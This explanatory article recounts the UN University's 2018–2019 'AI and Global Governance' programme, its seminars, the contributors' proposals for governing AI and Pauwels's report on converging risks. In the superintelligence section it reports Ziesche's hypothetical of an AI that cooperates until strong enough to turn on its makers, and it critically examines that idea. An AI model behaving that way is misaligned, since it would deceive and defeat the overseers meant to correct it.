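# The UN University "AI and Global Governance" programme, 2018–2019

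## What was the programme, and what did it do?

"AI and Global Governance" was a research and outreach programme on how the world should govern artificial intelligence. The United Nations University Centre for Policy Research (UNU-CPR), a think tank in New York, ran it from mid-2018 to autumn 2019. In that time the centre published a series of short articles by experts online, held seminars in and around UN headquarters, and issued a 76-page report on the risks of combining AI with other technologies. Eleonore Pauwels, a research fellow at the centre, led the work and wrote the report.

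Global governance is the collection of treaties, institutions, technical standards and informal habits through which states, companies and other actors handle cross-border problems without a world government. Diplomats use the term "multilateral system" for the UN and the other bodies through which states act together. UNU-CPR has an unusual place in that system because it belongs to the UN but does not speak for it. The General Assembly adopted the University's charter in 1973, and UNU-CPR (2024) traces its academic independence to that document. Its researchers can therefore air ideas that a UN department, which answers to member states, could hardly endorse, but no government has to take any notice of them.

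The UN was already working on AI by 2018. Government experts had been meeting formally in Geneva since 2017 to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a further human decision. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, and in 2018 they agreed on ten possible guiding principles. The UN's disarmament office reported in the 2019 edition of the United Nations compendium of AI activities that these principles covered the reach of international humanitarian law and the need to keep humans responsible.

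The other large effort was AI for Good, a series of summits organised by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for information and communication technologies. ITU hosted the first in Geneva on 7–9 June 2017 and published a report on it, *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017). By the second summit, in May 2018, the series had 32 UN partner agencies. Twenty-seven UN bodies then described their AI work in ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2018* (2018). Much of this work was practical. The civil aviation agency was training a neural network to sort safety notices to pilots, and the World Food Programme wanted software to find destroyed homes in drone photographs. UNU-CPR took up the broader question of who should set the rules for AI and whether the UN had any part in it.

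### The mandate

The programme began before it had its mandate. UNU-CPR staff wrote the centre's entry in the 2018 compendium before their first seminar that June, and described the seminar as the start of a year-long effort to encourage "informal reflection" on coordinated policy. The centre planned research with outside partners, public meetings and foresight (the structured study of possible futures). The entry begins with the convergence of AI, biotechnologies and other emerging technologies, so the programme's subject was already wider than AI.

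Three months after the seminar, Secretary-General António Guterres issued the *UN Secretary-General's Strategy on New Technologies* (2018). The Strategy, an internal document for the UN system, sets out five principles and four commitments on matters such as staff training and help for governments. Guterres mentioned UNU only in the last paragraph, where he wrote that his office, the UN's communications and IT departments and a reference group on new technology would work with UNU to set up "a digital participatory platform". People outside the UN would use it to say how the organisation could better engage with them and with new technologies. Guterres also wrote that he would adjust the Strategy from time to time.

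UNU-CPR launched its platform a month later. In the launch post, *AI & Global Governance*, Cockayne and Pauwels (2018) wrote that a mandate in the Strategy had "spurred on" the centre. That was a generous reading of the mandate, because Guterres had asked for a feedback channel on the UN's own approach to technology, in a paragraph that does not mention AI. UNU-CPR built a series of expert articles about governing AI. Cockayne and Pauwels did not mention revising the Strategy, but hoped the ideas would help member states and UN agencies think about their own roles. Still, the mandate let a small think tank cite the Secretary-General in support of its work, and that probably mattered more than how closely the platform matched his request.

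Fabrizio Hochschild, then Assistant Secretary-General for Strategic Coordination, also linked the programme to the Strategy. He gave a keynote at the June seminar, and Guterres later put the holder of that post in charge of carrying out the Strategy. This may be why UNU appears in the closing paragraph, though no document confirms it.

James Cockayne, who directed the University's New York office, opened the June seminar and co-signed the launch post. Pauwels ran the platform. She had been an official in the European Commission's directorate for science, economy and society, and then directed the Anticipatory Intelligence Lab at the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, according to her biography for the Bio Summit, a biology conference. The US Social Science Research Council says she spent ten years in the Wilson Center's science and technology programme. She worked there on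 the governance of technologies that combine with one another, including genome editing, which partly explains why a programme nominally about AI kept returning to biology.

### The platform

Cockayne and Pauwels opened their post of 14 October 2018 by asking whether the multilateral system would survive AI. They argued that AI might concentrate control over information in a few hands or spread it among many, and that either outcome would affect trust within countries and among states.

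They then asked contributors what kind of international competition AI would set off between political and economic systems, and whether national and international bodies had the knowledge and foresight to discuss its governance properly. They asked how policymakers could give companies enough regulatory certainty to use AI against disease, hunger and climate change, while giving the affected communities a role in governing it "or even control". They also asked how people with different interests could work together to spot the inequalities hidden in ordinary algorithmic designs. For readers inside the UN, they added the more uncomfortable question of whether a system built around states had any role in governing AI at all.

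On its page for the platform, United Nations University sorted the articles under three themes:

- *AI and the global order*: how AI changes the balance among states, and how multilateral institutions respond.
- *The governance of AI*: which frameworks could limit its risks and unintended consequences while keeping its social benefits.
- *The mapping of AI futures*: scenarios, and the tensions among those who design, pay for, deploy and regulate AI.

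Experts from around the world submitted articles, and UNU-CPR selected and edited the series. Cockayne and Pauwels wanted contributions from heads of AI laboratories, scholars of humanitarian work, and people who practised what the two called "AI from the streets", meaning citizen science and local innovation. A disclaimer marked the opinions as the authors' own, so the articles did not bind the University or the UN.

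The University then republished pieces on Our World, its online magazine, where they reached readers beyond policy specialists. According to the United Nations University listing, the launch post appeared there on 15 October 2018 with three articles. David Danks of Carnegie Mellon University wrote one, David Li of the Shenzhen Open Innovation Lab wrote another with Pauwels, and Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Mark Esposito proposed a charter of rights in the third. Li and Nitzberg had both spoken at the June seminar, so the centre evidently used it to find authors. The same listing shows at least four more articles by mid-November, from Rohinton Medhora of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, Tess Posner of the education group AI4ALL, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the risk consultant Daniel Wagner.

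### Events that UNU-CPR convened

The programme's first public act, and its largest meeting, was "Governing Artificial Intelligence", a seminar that UNU-CPR held with the International Peace Institute on 22 June 2018. The institute is a think tank across the street from UN headquarters, and the meeting filled its conference centre from nine in the morning until half past six. The organisers planned a live stream for a global audience. Greg Corrado, a principal scientist at Google, gave the other keynote beside Hochschild's. Each of the five sessions then had a moderator, four or five short opening statements, and questions. The agenda, International Peace Institute's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2018), lists these speakers:

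| Session | Opening statements |
|---|---|
| Does the AI race threaten international peace and security? | Amandeep Gill (India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament), Izumi Nakamitsu (UN disarmament chief), Jing de Jong-Chen (Microsoft), Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh (Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk) |
| Will AI bring sustainable development or unsustainable inequality? | Lana Zaki Nusseibeh (ambassador of the United Arab Emirates), Michael Sung (Fudan University), Eleonore Pauwels (UNU), David Li (Shenzhen Open Innovation Lab) |
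| What would effective global public policy on AI look like? | Juan Sandoval-Mendiolea (Mexico's deputy ambassador), Francesca Rossi (IBM), Urs Gasser (Harvard), Janet Haven (Data and Society), Craig Campbell (New York City mayor's office) |
| Why should we design and deploy human-compatible AI? | Andrew Gilmour (UN human rights office), Dinah PoKempner (Human Rights Watch), Mark Nitzberg (UC Berkeley), Joy Buolamwini (Algorithmic Justice League) |
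| Toward responsible governance of AI: how do we get there? | Sheila Jasanoff (Harvard), Gary Marcus (New York University), Danil Kerimi (World Economic Forum), Ursula Wynhoven (ITU) |

The organisers built disagreements into the sessions. For the first, they wrote that some people thought a global contest for AI and data was inevitable because digital markets reward whoever is already biggest, while others blamed governments for distorting free competition with protectionist policies. The third session was about the tension between "permissionless innovation", which lets developers build first and deal with concerns later, and the precautionary principle, which treats possible harm as reason enough to hold back. For the fourth, however, the organisers had largely decided that ethical principles for AI should build on human rights law, which states had already agreed to.

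No diplomat from any of the five permanent members of the Security Council was on the event's programme, although the organisers warned that at least four of the five had put AI at the centre of their grand strategies. Cockayne and Pauwels repeated that warning almost word for word in the launch post. India, the United Arab Emirates and Mexico had government speakers, and Finland's ambassador moderated the first session. Li and Sung represented China's technology scene, speaking for a laboratory and a university.

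Little record remains of what the speakers said that day. The closest is an interview that Pauwels and Li gave on the sidelines, published in the Global Observatory as *Artificial Intelligence and the Work of the UN*. Li wanted UN missions to put AI tools as close as possible to the people who would use them. He gave the example of malaria detection, where a local entrepreneur could build an open-source detector in a small community workshop. This would replace costly devices bought in one country and shipped to another, and keep the knowledge in the community. Pauwels called this a move from the "commodification" of AI to its democratisation. Li also dismissed the fear of mass job losses as a Western concern because, by his figure, 60 per cent of the world's people work in the informal economy and have no regular job to lose. Pauwels was more careful, saying that AI could certainly automate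 particular tasks, such as recognising tumours on scans.

Li and Pauwels differed on regulation. Li objected to describing AI as something like a nuclear bomb, to be contained and supervised, because that immediately raises the question of who would be in charge of containing it. Pauwels wanted a framework based on human rights to guide the design of algorithms. She said AI by itself was "just a form of enhanced computation", and she was interested in its combination with other technologies, such as databases of biometric data that thieves might steal. These combinations became the subject of her report.

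UNU-CPR also lists the report's launch among its own events. The event page, United Nations University's *A New Geopolitics of Converging Risks*, briefly describes the meeting's purpose but gives no date, venue or speakers. The report's date is a partial guide to when the launch took place. The UN library dates Pauwels (2019), *The new geopolitics of converging risks*, to 29 April 2019, and the University's entry in the 2019 compendium dates it to May. The report's own web page, United Nations University's *The New Geopolitics of Converging Risks* (2019), gives 3 January 2019, which looks like an error. UNU-CPR's list of past events, which seems to be in reverse chronological order, places the launch between two meetings of an anti-slavery finance project, held in September 2018 and September 2019. A launch in spring 2019 would fit this evidence, but that date is an inference.

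### Pauwels as a guest

More survives of what Pauwels said at events hosted by others. On 3 December 2018 she spoke at a seminar on "the New Geopolitics of Artificial Intelligence", hosted by the Policy and Mediation Division of the UN's Department of Political Affairs, which works to prevent and settle conflicts. According to the United Nations summary (2018), she said that the international community already distrusted AI and that the distrust would grow if governance did not keep up with innovation.

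Some of her examples were close to the division's daily work. A faked video could show a political candidate taking a bribe. Attackers could use AI to take over a politician's social media accounts and set off a crisis, or to tailor disinformation to individual voters. She also feared "cyber-colonization", in which outsiders gain strategic power over a region by collecting vast amounts of health, genetic and behavioural data about its population. She listed fewer civilian deaths in war, action against human trafficking, and better medicine as potential benefits. The summary presents the platform as UNU's response to these problems, a place for officials, companies and researchers to work on policy together. It records no questions or objections from the audience, so the mediators' reaction is unknown.

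The second occasion was a youth event at UN headquarters on 16 August 2019, which launched the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' Youth4Disarmament initiative. Bianco (2019) described it for the office in *UN Outreaches Youth with Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence*. Chris King, who headed the office's science and technology unit, moderated. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, argued that if people could not agree to keep the decision to kill away from an algorithm, they would struggle with AI in courts or on social media. Pauwels spoke about AI as an amplifier of other technologies, including cyber tools, biotechnology and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). She said that combining AI with these technologies would fundamentally change warfare, and suggested that designers could anticipate and reduce some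 threats before a product exists. The young participants asked about possible forms of governance, the role of non-military companies, and how to get a job in the field.

### How it ended

UNU-CPR does not seem to have announced the programme's end. The last known articles in the series date from August and September 2019, and Pauwels's fellowship covered 2018 and 2019. The University still devoted its whole entry in the 2019 compendium to the programme. It named Pauwels as the contact and credited the platform with having "begun to build a stronger connection" between the private sector and the UN, but gave no figures or examples of this.

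A year later the programme was no longer on the University's list of projects. In ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2020* (2020), the University reported three projects: a study of AI for water management, a consortium on AI ethics at its institute in Macau, and Code 8.7, through which UNU-CPR brought together AI researchers and campaigners against modern slavery. The platform and the 2019 report appear only as background to a passage on challenges. The contact listed is David Passarelli, UNU-CPR's executive director.

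The most likely explanation is that the programme depended on one person and stopped when she left. A lack of funding may also have contributed. The UN Research Institute for Social Development complained in the 2019 compendium that interest in technology and human rights was great but "difficult to convert into solid funding". It is not known whether UNU-CPR had the same trouble. The University later returned to the subject, and its web page *Governance of AI*, which collects its current work for UN delegates, has entries as recent as January 2026.

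## What did the contributors propose for governing AI?

After the launch post, the platform published at least 21 articles by 28 authors. Most were academics or think-tank researchers, along with a few UN staff and one diplomat. Several contributors wanted a new international body, others preferred to use existing rules and institutions, and a few were mainly concerned with who would gain or lose from AI.

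### Who wrote for the platform

The table gives each author's main affiliation at the time, drawn from the articles' biographical notes and from United Nations University's list of contributors.

| Kind of institution | Authors |
|---|---|
| Universities | David Danks (Carnegie Mellon), Olaf Groth and Mark Esposito (Hult International Business School), Mark Nitzberg (UC Berkeley), Joanna Bryson (Bath), Nicholas Wright (Georgetown), Yujia He (Hong Kong University of Science and Technology), Peter Cihon (Oxford), Soenke Ziesche (Maldives National University), Cynthia Weber (Sussex), Jolene Yiqiao Kong (Geneva Graduate Institute) |
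| Think tanks and research institutes | Rohinton Medhora (Centre for International Governance Innovation), Darrell West (Brookings), Vincent Boulanin (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute), Nicolas Miailhe (The Future Society), Clayton Besaw and John Filitz (One Earth Future) |
| UN bodies | Eleonore Pauwels (UNU-CPR), Odhran McCarthy (crime and justice research institute), Daanish Masood and Martin Waehlisch (UN staff), Richard Burzynski (UNAIDS) |
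| Education, rights and ethics groups | Tess Posner (AI4ALL), Jason Pielemeier (Global Network Initiative), Cansu Canca (AI Ethics Lab) |
| Business and innovation labs | David Li (Shenzhen Open Innovation Lab), Daniel Wagner (Country Risk Solutions) |
| Diplomacy | Eugenio Garcia (Brazil) |

In the launch post, Cockayne and Pauwels promised to bridge disciplines, sectors, regions and cultures. The series brought together philosophers, a computer scientist, a human rights lawyer and specialists in development, crime and arms control, but it was much less diverse by region. Nearly all the authors worked for institutions in North America or Europe, counting the UN's offices there. Li, Yujia He and Ziesche worked in Asia, and nobody in the table worked for an African institution.

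Industry was also thinly represented. No head of a corporate AI laboratory contributed, nor did anyone else from a large technology company. West, who worked at a think tank, wrote the article on what companies owe the public. Li was the closest to the "AI from the streets" that the centre had hoped for, and Nitzberg, who ran Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, was the closest to a laboratory head.

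Some of the material had been used before. *Future wars will be waged with robots. But so might future peace* (Masood and Waehlisch, 2019) appeared in Euronews almost four weeks before the University posted it, and Pielemeier reworked remarks from a workshop. The Masood and Waehlisch article was one of four on security, and the other three covered nuclear stability, autonomous weapons and policing. Most of the remaining articles dealt with rules, institutions and the distribution of gains.

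### A panel modelled on the climate panel

Miailhe (2018) made the fullest case for a new institution in *Why We Need an Intergovernmental Panel for Artificial Intelligence*. He began by arguing that digital markets tend to produce a single winner, and that some states were already enforcing ethics and safety standards less strictly than others. A state that listens to public demands for privacy and safety may fall behind in the short term, so the incentives favour a race to the bottom.

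People in different countries also accept different levels of risk. Miailhe cited a 2017 survey by the consultancy PwC, in which people in Nigeria, Turkey and South Africa were about twice as willing as people in Britain, Germany and Belgium to let an AI robot perform major surgery on them. He attributed this partly to need, since basic services are scarcer in Nigeria, Turkey and South Africa. A single global rulebook would therefore be hard to agree on, and he proposed to begin with the facts.

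Miailhe modelled his proposal on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN-backed body that reviews published science for governments and does no research of its own. He credited the IPCC with building an international consensus on the pace, causes and consequences of climate change, which became the foundation for the Paris Agreement. He saw AI as similarly complex, uncertain and ambiguous. An intergovernmental panel for AI, or IPAI, would gather a large group of scientists and experts from many disciplines, who would over time establish facts and benchmarks for measuring progress. It would be much larger than the Geneva expert group on autonomous weapons and have a much wider mandate.

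Two governments had already adopted the idea when he wrote. President Emmanuel Macron proposed such a panel in March 2018 with France's AI strategy, and Miailhe himself reported that Canada and France had announced plans for one at the beginning of December. His article appeared on 20 December. Its main use was therefore as advice on design, and the most useful part is his list of the IPCC's faults:

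- *Uncertainty.* The IPCC attaches set phrases to ranges of probability, so that "likely" means a chance of at least 66 per cent. Critics found its use of such labels imprecise.
- *Value judgements.* Assessors have to decide how much evidence is enough, and the role of their own values in those decisions was unclear. Critics also thought the IPCC insensitive to political, ethical and cultural context when it combined studies.
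- *Unreviewed literature.* Reports that no scientific journal has vetted, known as grey literature, need closer scrutiny. Miailhe thought this especially important for AI, where sound reports by national academies circulate beside articles that trade on fear and popular culture.

He said less about remedies. He thought the IPAI would need to be more transparent and more open to civil society "without imploding", but did not explain how a body of that size would manage it.

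Miailhe did not expect a panel to be enough. He wanted "soft" instruments, such as industry standards, codes of conduct and ethical principles, because people can revise them as the technology changes. His example was Ethically Aligned Design, a set of principles from the engineers' association IEEE. He also wanted "hard" instruments (binding laws) to stop careless competitors from gaining an advantage. He thought one such law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, might become a global standard.

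The comparison with climate holds in one important respect. Governments that distrust one another's experts need an account of the facts that they can all accept, and in 2018 they had none for AI. The comparison is weaker elsewhere because climate scientists measure agreed physical quantities, such as the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, and much of their data is public, while AI has no common measure and companies keep much of the evidence private. A full IPCC assessment also takes five to seven years, which is far too slow for AI. Miailhe complained that policymaking was slow but did not say how often his panel should report.

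Incentives also differ, because warming harms every country to some degree, whereas the leading AI powers expect to gain from being ahead. Even with the IPCC's reports, governments took 27 years from its founding in 1988 to reach the Paris Agreement. *A Seat at the Negotiating Table for AI?* (Ziesche, 2019) cited climate policy as a failure and blamed short-term politics and national interest for the lack of drastic action. That is compatible with the view that the IPCC did its job well, since it was governments that failed to do their part. But it follows that an IPAI would have done little on its own to stop the race that worried Miailhe. The French and Canadian plan became the Global Partnership on AI, which 15 founding members launched outside the UN in 2020. The General Assembly set up its own scientific panel only in 2025.

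### Smaller steps: taxes, standards and a charter

Medhora (2018), in *Three Paths Towards a Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, preferred to divide the problem into three. The first path was an ethical regime for algorithms, similar to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He had in mind cases like Amazon's recruitment software, which learned from ten years of applications, mostly from men, and marked down CVs that mentioned a women's chess club. The second path was taxation. A few multinational firms own most of the intellectual property behind AI, so they will collect most of the profits, and states need to cooperate to tax them. The third was development, for which he suggested technology transfers and more spending on global public goods.

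Taxation is the most concrete of the three, because finance ministries already negotiate over multinational profits and have a clear interest in the result. Medhora's legal model is weaker. He wrote that the International Court of Justice could ultimately penalise violations of the Declaration, but the court settles disputes between states, and the Declaration is not a binding treaty.

In *Using International Standards as an Agile Tool for Governance* (2019), Peter Cihon, then at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, identified three difficulties shared by new AI initiatives: involving people outside government, winning over the most important states, and keeping up with the technology. He thought that bodies that set technical standards, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), could help with all three. Their experts come from business, universities and government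 and work by consensus. They normally publish a standard within four years of starting work on it, whereas the OECD's privacy principles took nearly 40 years to acquire real force.

His best evidence was a compromise between China and the United States, which both wanted to lead the AI committee that ISO and its electrical counterpart created in 2018. They settled on an American secretariat, a chair who was a US employee of the Chinese company Huawei, and a first meeting in Beijing. China had stayed out of most other efforts to govern AI at that time, so its participation was an advantage.

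Cihon acknowledged that standards have limits. Firms usually adopt them voluntarily, and a malicious actor can ignore them. Businesses push first for standards that help them sell products, so safety standards may come late or never. Trade disputes could also politicise the standards committees. He saw standards as a complement to the IPAI, which he expected France and Canada to launch that August. This seems right, because a committee can specify how to test a system for robustness but has no authority to decide whether anyone should build it. Work on standards has continued at the UN, where a panel presented a database of AI standards in July 2025, according to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*.

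*A New Charter of Rights for the Global AI Revolution* (Groth, Nitzberg and Esposito, 2018) made the most ambitious institutional proposal, and one of the earliest. It called for a global institution, either independent or under the UN, in which governments, companies and others would track AI together under a founding charter. Members would have to accept that innovation, openness and equity outweigh sovereignty and national interests. The paper offered only a list of questions about the charter's contents, and it did not explain why a powerful state would accept this condition of membership.

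### Human rights, ethics and accountability

The nearest thing to a debate in the series concerned human rights. Jason Pielemeier, a lawyer who had worked on internet freedom at the US State Department, made the case for them in February 2019. In *The Advantages of Applying the International Human Rights Framework to Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he gave four reasons:

1. States have already agreed on the norms. Much of AI speeds up or refines decisions that existing rules cover, so it is quicker to adapt those rules than to write new ones.
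2. People around the world have used the language of rights for more than half a century, which makes it easier for newcomers to join the discussion.
3. Courts, treaty bodies and UN investigators already exist, and they can discuss the problems and sometimes enforce the answers.
4. Human rights offer a moral direction when trade-offs become discouraging.

Pielemeier anticipated the objection that human rights law mainly binds states, while companies make many of the important decisions about AI. He replied that the Universal Declaration addresses "every organ of society", and that the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights give companies a responsibility to respect rights. He conceded that states disagree about what particular rights mean, but doubted they would agree more if they started from a less established framework.

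Five months later, the philosopher Cansu Canca argued the other side in *Human Rights and AI Ethics* (2019). She did not name Pielemeier, but criticized a Harvard report he had also cited and the view that the Declaration could replace ethics because it is clear, universally accepted and a source of binding law. She answered that people also agree about ethics in general terms, since almost everyone values health, justice and self-government, and that the difficulty starts when two such values conflict.

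Canca's example was software that diagnoses disease. It can serve the rights to life and to an adequate standard of living, but developers need patients' data to build it, which threatens the right to privacy. If engineers can protect privacy completely, the conflict disappears, and utilitarians, Kantians and human rights lawyers will all approve. Canca held that if they cannot, and patients are dying in the meantime, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does not resolve the conflict, and national laws fill the gap with interpretations that are no longer universal. Ethical theory still offers a way to proceed. A utilitarian would look for the least total harm, a Kantian would ask what consent requires when data could be traced back to a person, and a theorist of justice would ask which groups bear the burden.

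Canca is right that the Declaration permits limits on rights for the sake of other people's rights but has no method for weighing one against another. Her argument is weaker against Pielemeier, who was defending a whole system of law and institutions. Human rights courts regularly deal with conflicts between rights by asking whether a restriction has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim, and goes no further than necessary. Judges applying the last test still need Canca's ethical reasoning to decide how much privacy a faster diagnosis is worth. But if a utilitarian and a Kantian disagree, there is no court of ethics with the authority to settle the matter for a hospital or a government.

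Human rights are best for establishing who must answer to whom, and ethics for working out what the answer should be. Later texts have tended to combine the two. For example, Chatham House, a London think tank, has noted that respect for human rights is the first value in UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Another contributor, Bryson, came to doubt the premise of universal agreement, and in *AI Is Not a Unitary Actor* (2024) criticised a UN interim report for using supposedly universal values to justify a universal regime, when legal diversity has its own benefits.

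In the series' last article, *How Should UN Agencies Respond to AI and Big Data?*, Kong, Burzynski and Weber (2019) described a practical case much like Canca's: a prototype HIV test that plugs into a smartphone and gives a result in 15 minutes. The phone might also expose the user's HIV status. They asked whether the device serves people better than the low-tech home tests already on sale. This is a good question to ask before weighing rights, because a safer alternative sometimes makes the trade-off unnecessary.

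Bryson argued in her article for the platform, *No One Should Trust AI* (2018), that people should not need to trust AI, because engineers can build systems so that the humans behind them remain accountable. She defined trust as a relationship between peers in which one believes the other's promises, and said that AI cannot be anyone's peer because it is a set of techniques for building software. She answered the objection that machine learning is too opaque for accountability by noting that human brains are even more opaque, and that societies have held banks and governments to account for centuries by keeping records of who did what.

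She wanted developers to log who wrote the code, when and why, and which data and libraries they used. They should test the software before release and monitor it afterwards. If it causes damage, they should be liable unless they can prove they took these steps. Local prosecutors would do most of the enforcement, and treaties would coordinate it across borders. She also opposed giving AI systems legal personhood. She argued that punishment works because people suffer when they lose money, liberty or status, and that no one can build a machine that punishment would deter in the same way. An AI with legal personhood would be "the ultimate shell company", useful mainly to people avoiding their obligations.

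Bryson understated how hard it is to explain an AI system's decisions. She wrote that after every death involving a driverless car, the world knew within a week why the car had acted as it did. But a log of sensor readings does not show how a large neural network turned those readings into a decision. Her proposal hardly depends on such an explanation, since a court does not need to understand the network to find a company negligent for skipping its tests.

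In *The Role of Global Corporations in AI Ethics*, West (2018) asked companies to keep similar records, which West called audit trails. The paper also called for staff ethicists, published codes, review boards, training and a way to compensate people harmed by AI. In an August 2018 Brookings survey, between 55 and 67 per cent of American respondents supported each measure. West relied mostly on companies to act voluntarily. Bryson's scheme gives them a stronger reason to act, because a company without records would lose in court.

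### Who gains from AI

Medhora thought AI might close the usual route out of poverty. Since the industrial revolution, countries have grown richer by moving large numbers of workers into simple manufacturing and then making more valuable products. If machines take the simple jobs, the next group of poor countries can't start this way.

Evidence from China partly supports him. In *Developing Resilient Economies in the Age of AI* (2018), Yujia He reported that Foxconn, which assembles electronics for Apple, had replaced 60,000 workers with robots. Yet China's digital economy created 2.8 million jobs in 2016, helped by early public spending on broadband and by partnerships between schools and companies. Some of the new work was insecure. A Chinese firm with fewer than 100 workers and vocational students could label 60,000 images in a week to train AI systems, a task that better algorithms may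 soon make unnecessary. Yujia He wanted a UN-led regime that included governments, firms, trade unions and educators to channel money and technical help to poorer countries.

In *AI in Africa is a Double-Edged Sword*, Besaw and Filitz (2019) looked at weak states. Start-ups in Ghana and Nigeria were using AI to ease doctor shortages, while Zimbabwe's government was collecting images of citizens' faces with Chinese help. Besaw and Filitz imagined a Boko Haram supporter faking an inflammatory recording of officials to stir up religious conflict. They recommended a common framework for internet technologies and training for officials in digital forensics, so that governments could expose such fakes quickly. They also insisted on including African experts, which the platform itself failed to do.

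In *Artificial Intelligence for All*, Posner (2018) proposed to remedy biased systems by bringing under-represented people into the field from the start. Her evidence came largely from her own organisation, where 97 per cent of former students felt part of the AI community. That is weak evidence that the systems they go on to build are fairer. Training more developers also does not by itself spread computing power or profits among countries.

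The gap that worried the contributors remained in August 2026, when Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* reported that most advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capability were in the United States and China. Poorer countries have also had little say in AI governance. The co-chairs of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI wrote in The Jordan Times that 118 countries had taken part in none of the major non-UN governance efforts they sampled, and that only seven had taken part in all of them.

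### Superintelligence and a seat for machines

Very little of the series covered advanced AI. Ziesche wrote the only article mainly about it, and Wright devoted one of three parts to it.

Wright (2018), in *Three Distinct AI Challenges for the UN*, separated the "singularity", in which AI surpasses human intelligence and escapes control, from the upheaval in work and warfare and from the rise of "digital authoritarianism". He thought that superintelligence was probably at least a couple of decades away and that nobody could plan for it in much detail. States would have to manage it as they had managed nuclear weapons, with care, luck and imperfect results. He doubted that anyone could persuade Russian, Chinese or American leaders to stop programmes they considered vital to their security.

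Wright considered the disruption to work a serious but familiar problem, to be handled through retraining and the welfare state. He worried more about authoritarianism. Oppressive governments had usually stayed poor, but AI might let a large industrial state grow rich while watching its citizens closely. China was building such a system and had supplied surveillance equipment to countries including Ethiopia, Iran and Zambia. Wright thought outsiders could do little to change China's course. He advised the UN to manage the rivalry, protect human rights and keep space open for democratic societies. He also advised democracies to limit how their own governments and companies used mass data.

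Ziesche, a former UN humanitarian official, argued that diplomats should address superintelligence now because no one knows when it will arrive. He drew on the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky to describe the "value-loading problem", the difficulty of making a system pursue human goals when humans can barely define them. He proposed that states restrain the AI race by treaty, with a UN body verifying compliance much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear safety.

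However, software is harder to inspect than the nuclear material that IAEA inspectors count and weigh, because it can be copied without trace. The closest equivalent to nuclear inspections would be to monitor the chips and data centres that large AI systems need, but Ziesche did not discuss this. Wright also warned that decades of effort against nuclear proliferation had not stopped North Korea.

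Ziesche also wrote that if AI systems acquire moral status, excluding them from government might become a new form of discrimination, and that the UN should consider whether its institutions could include them. He added that they might reason better than people about long-term problems. Bryson's position was nearly the opposite, since she thought legal standing for machines would mostly help their owners escape blame. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with Ziesche's own warning that a system might cooperate until it was strong enough to turn on its makers, in which case a role in government would give it influence just when that was most dangerous. Ziesche recognised the difficulty and asked for careful thought before anyone acted on the idea.

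## What were "converging risks", and has the analysis held up?

Most contributors to the platform wrote about how to govern AI itself. Pauwels worried more about what people would do by combining it with biotechnology, cyber tools, robotics, industrial 3D printing and software that detects emotions. She called this combination AI convergence. All of these technologies are dual-use, meaning they serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. The "converging risks" in the title of her 2019 report are the dangers of combining them.

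She gave the argument in compact form in *UN Chronicle*, a magazine of the United Nations (2018):

1. AI finds patterns in very large sets of data. Scientists and companies now collect such data about people's genes, brains and behaviour, so AI offers new ways to understand people and perhaps to control them.
2. The tools are spreading beyond the control of states, and a wide range of private actors can obtain them.
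3. Responsibility spreads too. Developers, users and hackers may all contribute to the same harm. Pauwels called this "atomized responsibility".
4. The UN works between states. Private companies own most of the data and understand the algorithms better, so the UN struggles to foresee harm of this kind or to prevent it.

This mattered for the UN's prevention agenda, its effort to avert conflicts and crises. Pauwels thought AI could also help with that work. She cited a World Bank project to detect food crises before they become famines, and software that diagnoses eye disease in rural India, where specialists are scarce.

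Other researchers had similar ideas. Surber (2019), in *Managing the risks and rewards of emerging technologies*, wanted to break up the "silos" in which governments deal separately with nuclear, biological, cyber and autonomous weapons. *Bio Plus X* (2019), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), covered biotechnology in combination with other technologies, and Pauwels wrote a background paper for it. Pauwels added the link to the UN's work on preventing conflict.

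### Emotions, elections and laboratory data

Affective computing is software that infers feelings from faces, voices and behaviour. Pauwels expected it to improve medicine and teaching, but also to make surveillance far more intimate. She described a talking doll that sent children's voices and emotional data to the cloud, prompting a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission and a ban in Germany. In China, officials had collected photos and saliva samples from 5,000 school students without informed consent for a database of faces and genomes. She argued that the UN would find it harder to detect human rights violations and protect people from them if governments and companies could read people this closely and nudge their behaviour.

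Some of this evidence is thin. Pauwels wrote that American courts already used emotional analysis to detect remorse, but her source was the website of a company that sells such software for video depositions. She also assumed that the software works. If it mistakes a nervous witness for a remorseless one, the danger is a wrong judgement, which calls for different safeguards from those needed when software reads emotions accurately. The worry has lasted, and since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

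Her second example was forged video. In *The new geopolitics of artificial intelligence*, published by the World Economic Forum, Pauwels imagined a fake that showed officials laundering money, released on the eve of an election. A forgery released that late can sway voters before anyone exposes it. Other fakes might warn of an epidemic that does not exist, or invent an incident that sets two states against each other. She feared even more that, over time, citizens would stop trusting their governments and states would stop trusting one another.

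She supported this with cases of deadly rumours. In India in the summer of 2018, social media messages accusing certain groups of abducting children led to more than 30 deaths. This is good evidence that false stories kill people, but nobody needed AI to write those messages, so they are only weak evidence of how much worse realistic forgeries would make things.

Pauwels wrote about corrupted data in *From drone swarms to modified E. Coli*, published by the World Economic Forum as the 2019 report came out. Researchers had just built malware that could add false tumours to hospital scans, and the altered images fooled skilled doctors. Attackers could use it to have healthy people sent for chemotherapy and sick people sent home. Pauwels called this "data-poisoning", a term she used for any manipulation of data meant to deceive. Computer scientists usually reserve it for tampering with the data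 that an AI system learns from. The two problems need different defences, because a hospital can protect its scans with digital signatures, while a developer has to check where training data came from.

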